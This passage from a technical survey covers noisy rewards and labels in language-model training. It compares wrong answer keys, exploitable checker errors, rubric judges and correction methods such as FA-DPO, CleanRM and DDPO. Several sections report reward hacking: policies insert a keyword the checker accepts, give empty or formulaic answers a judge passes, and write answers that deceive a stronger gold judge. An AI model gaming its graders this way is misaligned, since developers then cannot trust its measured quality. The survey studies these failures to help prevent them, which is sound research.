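Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems gave a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correct keys did, and about the same as rewarding any answer in the required format. A key of random whole numbers was worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score, depending on the benchmark. Human errors and the model's own errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to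 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

The two papers found similar losses, although Lv and colleagues describe their result as robustness and Zhu and Kang describe theirs as destruction. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answer keys were wrong. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed.

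Wrong keys did less damage than reversed rewards at the same nominal error rate. Reversing half the rewards stopped learning altogether. The signal factor explains the difference. A wrong key rejects the correct answer, but it accepts only the wrong answers that match it. If half the keys are wrong and 30 per cent of the policy's wrong answers match a wrong key, the false-negative rate is 50 per cent, the false-positive rate is 15 per cent, and J is 0.35, compared with zero when half the rewards are reversed.

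The same reasoning fails when every key is wrong. J is then below zero, so wrong answers should come to dominate, but the trained policy did better than the untrained model on the first attempt. It had probably learned little besides the answer format. When both models had several attempts per problem, the trained one solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer. With random numbers as keys, J is close to zero, so accuracy should have stayed about the same instead of falling.

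### Errors that the policy can exploit

The policy can't make a wrong answer key affect other questions, but when an error is tied to a property of the answer, the policy can add that property to all its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared errors of this second kind with random errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The correct answer was always known, so they could insert an error of their choice into a perfect checker and still measure true accuracy. The models solved about 20 per cent of the problems at the start and reached about 90 per cent when trained with a perfect checker.

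| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one, on one side only | Ends lower still, especially for OLMo |
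| Accepts any answer that contains a set keyword | Stalls or collapses, depending on the keyword |

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen began to answer in Chinese and then learned to do the sums. False positives earned reward, so the policy learned to produce them. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps. From then on, almost every answer in a group had the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a training signal.

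Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker, 64.3 per cent with one keyword and 0.6 per cent with another. The policies changed their style of answering as well as inserting the keyword. With the first keyword, the new style still included careful arithmetic, but with the second, the policies stopped working out the result properly.

Suppose a policy solves 60 per cent of problems in its normal style and 5 per cent in another style, and the judge accepts every answer in the other style. Normal answers get an average reward of 0.6 and the others get 1, so training moves the policy towards the other style until it uses nothing else and its accuracy falls to 5 per cent. If the policy could solve 60 per cent of problems in either style, training would leave its accuracy at 60 per cent.

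To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage. They score each answer with the perfect checker, compare its score with those of the other answers to the same question, and average the result over all answers that contain the pattern. A positive value means that answers with the pattern are better than average. They then trained policies with many three-word patterns as the trigger. Patterns that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common patterns with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a positive value could also spread, because the policy learned them along with correct answers. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm.

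J could not have predicted these outcomes. The keyword checkers never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero, but accuracy still dropped to 0.6 per cent. With the checker that rejected English, J was close to zero at the start, yet the policy learned. The one-sided tolerance accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, and so had a lower initial error rate, but it led to worse policies, apparently because it pushed all the estimates in the same direction.

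J therefore predicts learning speed when errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. When errors depend on something else that the policy can change, the judge's error rates change too, and the J measured before training no longer applies. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but even the current value of J does not show a shift from one kind of answer to another.

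Consistency can therefore be a disadvantage in an LM judge that supplies rewards, because a policy can exploit a consistent error every time but a random one only some of the time. In the example above, if the judge accepted wrong answers in the second style only half the time, that style would get an average reward of about 0.53, less than the normal style gets. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the arithmetic runs, the policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

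These experiments used small models, one narrow task and errors that researchers designed. Real judges have several faults at once, and these may interact.

### How accurate a real judge has to be

Studies of real judges show that a judge's accuracy affects the policy but doesn't reliably predict how good the policy will be. In *VerifyBench*, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, judges with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less made the policy worse than before training, and judges with 92 per cent or more improved it. The results don't show what happens between those two levels.

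A judge accuracy of 81 per cent is also not a general threshold. If half the test answers were correct, it corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should have slowed the policy's learning, not made the policy worse, so the weaker judges' errors were probably systematic. A judge with the same accuracy but less exploitable errors might have improved the policy.

Other comparisons in the survey point the same way:

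- Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned LM judge was more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers. When they used it to give rewards, the learned reward and true accuracy parted ways after about 450 steps.
- A judge called xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based program Math-Verify, but as a source of rewards it improved the policy by only 0.8 points.
- Zhang (2026) trained a policy with incomplete tests that accepted some faulty programs. Its training reward was 8.4 points too high, yet accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The policy had not learned to produce more of the programs that the tests wrongly accepted.

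In several other runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies learned to produce empty or formulaic answers that an LM judge accepted as correct.

A judge's error rates can change even if the policy doesn't exploit its errors. In Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), a judge assessed answers from models of different strengths without seeing the solutions. It rejected 68 per cent of the weaker models' wrong answers but only 17 per cent of the stronger ones', presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. They did not train a policy against the judge, but the judge could also reject a smaller share of a policy's wrong answers as the policy improves during training. Developers who measure the judge's accuracy only on the starting model's answers would miss this decline.

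A judge with known flaws can still be useful where no answer key exists. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to do tasks on a computer desktop. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Training on these judgments raised the success rate on three benchmarks by an average of about 7.5 percentage points over the untrained agent, and adjusting the rewards for the judge's error rates added another 5.1. The benchmarks check success independently of the judge.

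Desktop tasks have a definite outcome even if the judge sometimes misjudges it. For example, an agent has either saved the file in the right folder or it hasn't.

### Rewards without a reference answer

Requests for a poem or medical advice often have no single correct answer, so J is undefined until researchers choose a reference. Researchers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge considers met. They can then measure the judge's error rate on each criterion, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of stronger models.

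*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) compares a weak judge with a panel of leading models. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak judge had 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives on medical rubrics. If these are shares of the unmet and met criteria respectively, its J was 0.83. During training, among the criteria for which the judge newly gave credit, the share that the policy had not met grew from 39 to 65 per cent. In the arithmetic experiments too, a low error rate at the start didn't prevent exploitation later.

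A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The policy had met the rubric's criteria but become worse in ways they did not cover, and a better judge can't correct this because the error is in the rubric.

Answer keys can be wrong too, but the problem is more serious for preferences, where no list of criteria captures everything that people value. The quality of the rubric affects the policy directly. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when the rubrics were written with access to reference answers, and 32.0 when they were not. In another experiment, reversing the criteria lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some out lowered it only gradually. Gupta and Joshi compare reversed criteria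 to a negative J and missing criteria to a small positive J.

The finding that a policy can exploit only errors it can discover also seems to extend to rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built eight biases into a rubric judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less closely related to the task. A short training run could therefore make a biased judge look safe.

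As in mathematics, a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with rewards from a judge that worked through a checklist. This judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but the policies trained with it were better. Splitting the judgement into separate criteria may leave fewer errors for a policy to exploit, although the comparison does not isolate that cause.

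The accuracy thresholds of 81 and 92 per cent from verifiable tasks are harder to carry over, because answers to those tasks are definitely right or wrong, while the models that judge rubrics disagree about many criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges (the average of their accuracy on criteria that were met and on those that were not) ranged from 56 to 85 per cent. That corresponds to a J between 0.11 and 0.70. A majority vote among judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, since many of them make the same mistakes.

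Most of these studies use other models as the reference, and a policy can learn to fool those too. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with LM judges and evaluated them with a stronger "gold" judge. Policies exploited the judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first scored well with the gold judge, including an 89.6 per cent win rate on a creative-writing benchmark, but they did so partly with answers that deceived the gold judge as well. Human evaluators would have to determine whether such answers are better.

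## Tests of methods for correcting label errors

How well developers can correct label errors depends on the pattern of the errors. If every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped at random, developers can build a single flip rate into the training loss. If the rate varies between pairs, they have to estimate it for each one. If an LM judge repeats the same mistake every time, developers can't detect the mistake from its labels alone and need labels from another source.

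### Uniform flips

Label smoothing, the simplest correction, treats every label as slightly uncertain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the loss for a reward model as

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log σ(−gap)

where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected). With α = 0.25, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, where the model gives the chosen answer a 75 per cent probability, even if every label on the pair agrees. Researchers call DPO with the same change cDPO.

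Label smoothing limits the reward model's confidence but doesn't correct flipped labels. Suppose answer A is always better than answer B, and random flips reverse 25 per cent of the labels. Ordinary training then fits a reward gap of 1.10 between A and B. Smoothing with α = 0.25 lowers the gap to 0.51, because its average effect is the same as a second round of flips. Smoothing is more useful when labels are too consistent. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Smoothing prevented this and made the model considerably more accurate.

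The unbiased loss does undo the flips, provided developers know the flip rate ρ. It comes from inverting the flip formula:

corrected loss = ((1 − ρ) × loss(label) − ρ × loss(opposite label)) / (1 − 2ρ)

At a flip rate of 25 per cent, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus half the loss for the opposite one. Suppose the reward model scores A 0.85 above B, so the uncorrected loss is 0.36 for a label favouring A and 1.21 for a label favouring B. The corrected losses are then −0.07 and 1.63. If A is better and a quarter of the labels flip, the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.07) + 0.25 × 1.63, or about 0.36, the same as the uncorrected loss for an unflipped label.

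The correction also increases the variance of the loss. The two possible losses now differ by 1.70 instead of 0.85, so the flips add four times as much variance as before. The correction restores the size of the reward gaps but not the information that the flips destroyed, so developers still need more labels.

A third option, forward correction, adjusts the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the loss is −log((1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p)). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a policy towards the recorded choice at a flip rate of 25 per cent. It uses formulas from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*:

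| Loss | Policy gives the recorded choice 95% | Policy gives it 5% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO) | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Forward correction | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Forward correction gives almost no weight to a label that is very unlikely under the policy, while the unbiased loss gives such a label the most weight. The unbiased loss also keeps strengthening the policy's preference for the labelled response after the policy already favours it. If each pair has only one label, a policy that can memorise individual pairs will therefore increase its preference for the wrong response in mislabelled pairs without limit under this loss.

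### Errors that vary from pair to pair

When a reward model disagrees with a label it was trained on, the label may be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their reward gaps (the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's) for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. As a check, they had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with 95.6 per cent of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4 per cent where the gap was near zero, and 16.4 per cent on the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

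Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made that data useful. They report that reward models trained with their corrections made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final policies. However, GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set used for analysis, so part of the gain in accuracy may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4.

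Voting finds labels that contradict the rest of the data, but those labels may be correct. If all ten reward models have learned to favour longer answers, the suspicious labels will include correct ones that favour a short answer, and reversing them would strengthen the bias.

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip rate for each pair during policy training and uses it for forward correction. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit DPO rewards. When the predicted rate is above one half, training moves the policy towards the answer marked as rejected.

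FA-DPO needs no clean labels, but its two guarantees depend on each other. One theorem shows that the policy is correct if the flip rates are correct, and the other shows that the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones if the policy is correct. In practice, the policy has to learn enough from the correct labels early on for the flip model to start learning. HH Golden is a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. With 20 per cent of its labels flipped, accuracy was 77 to 85 per cent without an initial phase for training the flip model and 97 to 99 per cent with one.

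To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed the label on every pair whose features gave it a high enough score. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is measured on unflipped test labels, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the win rate against the starting model:

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
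|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, FA-DPO was about 17 points more accurate than cDPO, but its win rate was less than 3 points higher. That difference is uncertain because each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gain in win rate was clearer for Llama-3.1-8B, where FA-DPO had a win rate of 68.5 per cent and the best alternatives had 56.1 per cent. On the original labels, which contain only the errors already in UltraFeedback, FA-DPO made the one-billion-parameter model more accurate but did not raise its win rate.

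The test also suits FA-DPO because the flips depended on the kind of features it uses. Its flip model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities, even though Xu and colleagues gave the model only the lengths. A judge's preference for length would be harder to correct, because FA-DPO uses the average length and the absolute difference in length, which stay the same whichever answer is marked as chosen. It can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the labels favouring the longer answer are the unreliable ones.

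### Using a few clean labels

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers, but many click a "like" button. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects labels that approve or reject a single answer, such as these clicks, and leaves pairwise labels to future work.

CleanRM estimates two error rates for each answer: ν, the chance that the label approves it if it is bad, and μ, the chance that the label rejects it if it is good. It then converts the recorded label r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, into

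recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With ν = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, an approval becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29. These recovered labels average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. A small network predicts the two error rates from the text, and training adjusts it until the recovered labels match the clean labels of similar answers. The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs items in two sets so that the total distance between paired items is as small as possible. CleanRM then trains the reward model with a version of the unbiased loss that uses both rates.

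*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes SelectiveRM, an earlier method from some of the same researchers that needs no clean labels. It matches each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the worst matches, so labels that contradict those of similar answers have no effect on training. The share left out equals the estimated flip rate.

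Pan and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. They kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that depended on another reward model's prediction for each answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
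| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a flip rate for each answer clearly helped when the flips varied by answer. But SelectiveRM achieved at least three quarters of CleanRM's improvement without any clean labels. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5 per cent. Since all the methods started from an existing reward model, training on those few labels alone might have improved it considerably.

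R² also depends on the scale of a model's predictions. If label flips shrink a perfect model's predictions from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.8, R² drops from 1 to 0.84 on balanced data, although the order of the answers stays the same. Part of the improvement may therefore come from undoing this shrinkage.

The policy results suggest that the order improved too, because Pan and colleagues trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards anyway. They used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested the policies on harmful requests. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test was 66.5 per cent without correction, 74.9 per cent with the best competing method and 79.4 per cent with CleanRM. In the earlier paper, where 20 per cent of labels were flipped, SelectiveRM raised a different policy's score on the same test only from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent.

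These scores count refusals as safe and don't measure helpfulness. Both papers also stopped training after 20 steps to avoid overoptimisation, so neither tested whether better labels delay it.

Noiseless mistakes are a problem for CleanRM, whose formula requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer. If a judge always approves a particular kind of bad answer, ν is 1 for those answers and the formula fails. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns of a related weakness in SelectiveRM, which may fail when the noise resembles a systematic pattern.

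### Correcting a judge with human labels

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* allows for errors that a judge always makes, because it compares the judge's labels directly with human ones. Its debiased DPO (DDPO) uses a large set of pairs that the judge has labelled and a small set that both the judge and people have labelled:

corrected loss = loss(judge, large set) − [loss(judge, small set) − loss(people, small set)]

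The expression in brackets estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss.

As a simpler example of the same calculation, with a single number, suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 80 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge also prefers the longer answer 80 per cent of the time, but people prefer it only 60 per cent of the time. The corrected estimate of how often people prefer the longer answer is 80 − (80 − 60) = 60 per cent.

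The judge's labels make this estimate more precise, but not by much. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 per cent of pairs, always because the judge prefers the longer answer, the combined labels are as informative as about 710 human labels. If they disagree on 25 per cent, with a few of the disagreements in the other direction, the combined labels are worth about 550. GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed on helpfulness about 25 per cent of the time in *RMB*. Random errors in the human labels add to the disagreement, so even a good judge contributes less.

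DDPO assumes that the pairs labelled by people are representative of the rest. If a different model wrote the answers in those pairs, the method reweights them by their relative probability under the two models. This reweighting fails when one model almost never writes what the other does. The method also treats human labels as correct, so it keeps any bias that people share.

In the main tests, random flips reversed 40 per cent of the labels, and a random fifth of the pairs then also received their original labels. The table compares DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and on fully correct ones. Opponents and evaluators differ between rows, so the win rates are comparable only within a row:

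| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows provide little evidence about judge bias, because random flips do not systematically favour any kind of response. The paper also does not report results for a policy trained on the human labels alone, which might have done about as well as DDPO. People supplied correct labels for 20 per cent of the dataset. By the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule, labels with 40 per cent flips carry only 4 per cent of the information in correct ones, so the noisy labels on the other 80 per cent add about as much information as correct labels on 3 per cent of the dataset.

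The last row is a better test of bias because the errors came from a real judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Labels from the much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for human labels, and the two models agreed on 62 per cent of pairs. DDPO closed 60 per cent of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on correct ones. But Qwen3-30B also evaluated the policies, so the result shows only that DDPO can move a policy towards the preferences of the model that supplied the corrections.

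The paper's other method, debiased IPO (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, and corrects the judge's estimate in a similar way. A variant called DIPO+ gives the human labels extra weight, and it beat DIPO in every test. With Qwen3-30B as the judge and gpt-oss-20b in place of people, the win rates for summaries were 77.6 per cent without correction, 79.0 with DIPO and 82.4 with DIPO+. When a judge often disagrees with people, subtracting its estimated bias adds noise, and the human labels should get more weight than DIPO gives them.

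*Hybrid Preferences* instead routes each pair either to people or to a model. This makes sense if developers can predict where the judge will fail. They might send tax questions to experts and leave simple factual ones to the judge. But routing doesn't correct the labels the judge still supplies. It also conflicts with DDPO's assumption, because if people label only the difficult pairs, the judge's error rate on those pairs will overstate its bias on the rest. Developers who want to use both methods also need human labels on some randomly chosen pairs.

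### Soft labels for consistent judges

Even correct labels cause trouble if they are noiseless, because they leave the size of the reward gaps undetermined. One remedy is to train on the judge's probability instead of its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it gives one, and developers can use this probability p as a soft label:

loss = −p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap)

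This is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair, so the best gap is finite unless the judge is completely certain. If the probabilities aren't available, developers can ask the judge several times and use the share of votes, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* suggests for DIPO.

Geometric-averaged preference optimisation instead uses the probability p to scale the gap in DPO's loss, multiplying it by 2p − 1. A pair with p = 0.5 then has no effect, and one with p = 0.7 starts with 40 per cent of the usual gradient. This keeps pairs with p near 0.5 from dominating training, but it sets no target for the gap, because a wider gap still lowers the loss for any p above 0.5.

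Both methods assume that the judge's probability roughly matches the share of people who prefer an answer, but it may not. On the bread question, a judge may give A a probability of 0.99 because B contains a factual error, even though 30 per cent of people prefer B. Using 0.99 as the soft label then gives a gap of 4.6 instead of 0.85. A judge can also give a probability near 0.5 for a pair on which people agree, for instance because it favours whichever answer comes first.

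Repeated votes measure how much the judge varies between runs. In the Gemini pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated votes would still have given hard labels of 0 or 1 to 40 of the 50 pairs.

Developers can recalibrate a judge with human labels. If people agree with only 70 per cent of the labels to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.99, developers can replace 0.99 with 0.7. This corrects the judge's average confidence but gives the same value to pairs on which everyone agrees with the judge and pairs on which most people disagree with it.

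### Correcting rewards during reinforcement learning

CleanRM's formula for recovering labels also works for rewards if ν is the checker's false-positive rate and μ its false-negative rate. The divisor 1 − μ − ν is then the signal factor J. With the same rates as before, developers would replace a reward of 1 with 1.14 and a reward of 0 with −0.29, so that correct answers receive 1 on average and wrong ones receive 0. Dividing by J restores the signal's strength relative to a KL penalty, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

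This correction has no effect in GRPO if developers use the same two error rates for every answer to a question, because it then only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. For the correction to have an effect, developers have to use rates that differ between answers to the same question or apply the correction after the normalisation. Correcting for the judge's error rates did help Sumyk and Kosovan's computer-use agents.

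The correction also requires error rates to stay constant during training. If the policy starts giving a style of wrong answer that the judge always accepts, each such answer earns 1.14 after the correction. A correct answer earns 1 on average, so training still pushes the policy toward that style. Developers would have to measure the error rates often on the policy's current answers, using a trusted reference and separating different kinds of answer, because a policy can learn to exploit an error within about 50 steps, as in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Once J reaches zero, no correction can recover the signal.

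The table lists the methods with reported tests, the errors they assume and the errors on which researchers tested them:

| Method | Error assumed | Human or clean labels needed | Error on which it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Uniform flips | None | Flips chosen by features such as length |
| Unbiased loss | Uniform flips at a known rate | Enough to estimate the rate | Flips chosen by features such as length |
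| Reward-model votes | Labels that contradict the rest of the data | None | Existing errors in HH-RLHF, as judged by GPT-4 |
| SelectiveRM | Labels that contradict those of similar answers | None | Simulated flips, mainly 20% |
| FA-DPO | Flips predictable from length, probability and implicit reward | None | Flips of 10–40%, chosen by similar features |
| CleanRM | Error rates that vary by answer | 5% of the training data in the main test | Simulated flips that varied by answer |
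| DDPO and DIPO | Any difference between judge and human labels | 20% of pairs in the main tests | 40% random flips, and one model's differences from another |
| Reward correction | Known, stable false-positive and false-negative rates | Enough to measure both rates | A vision-language judge's errors on desktop tasks |
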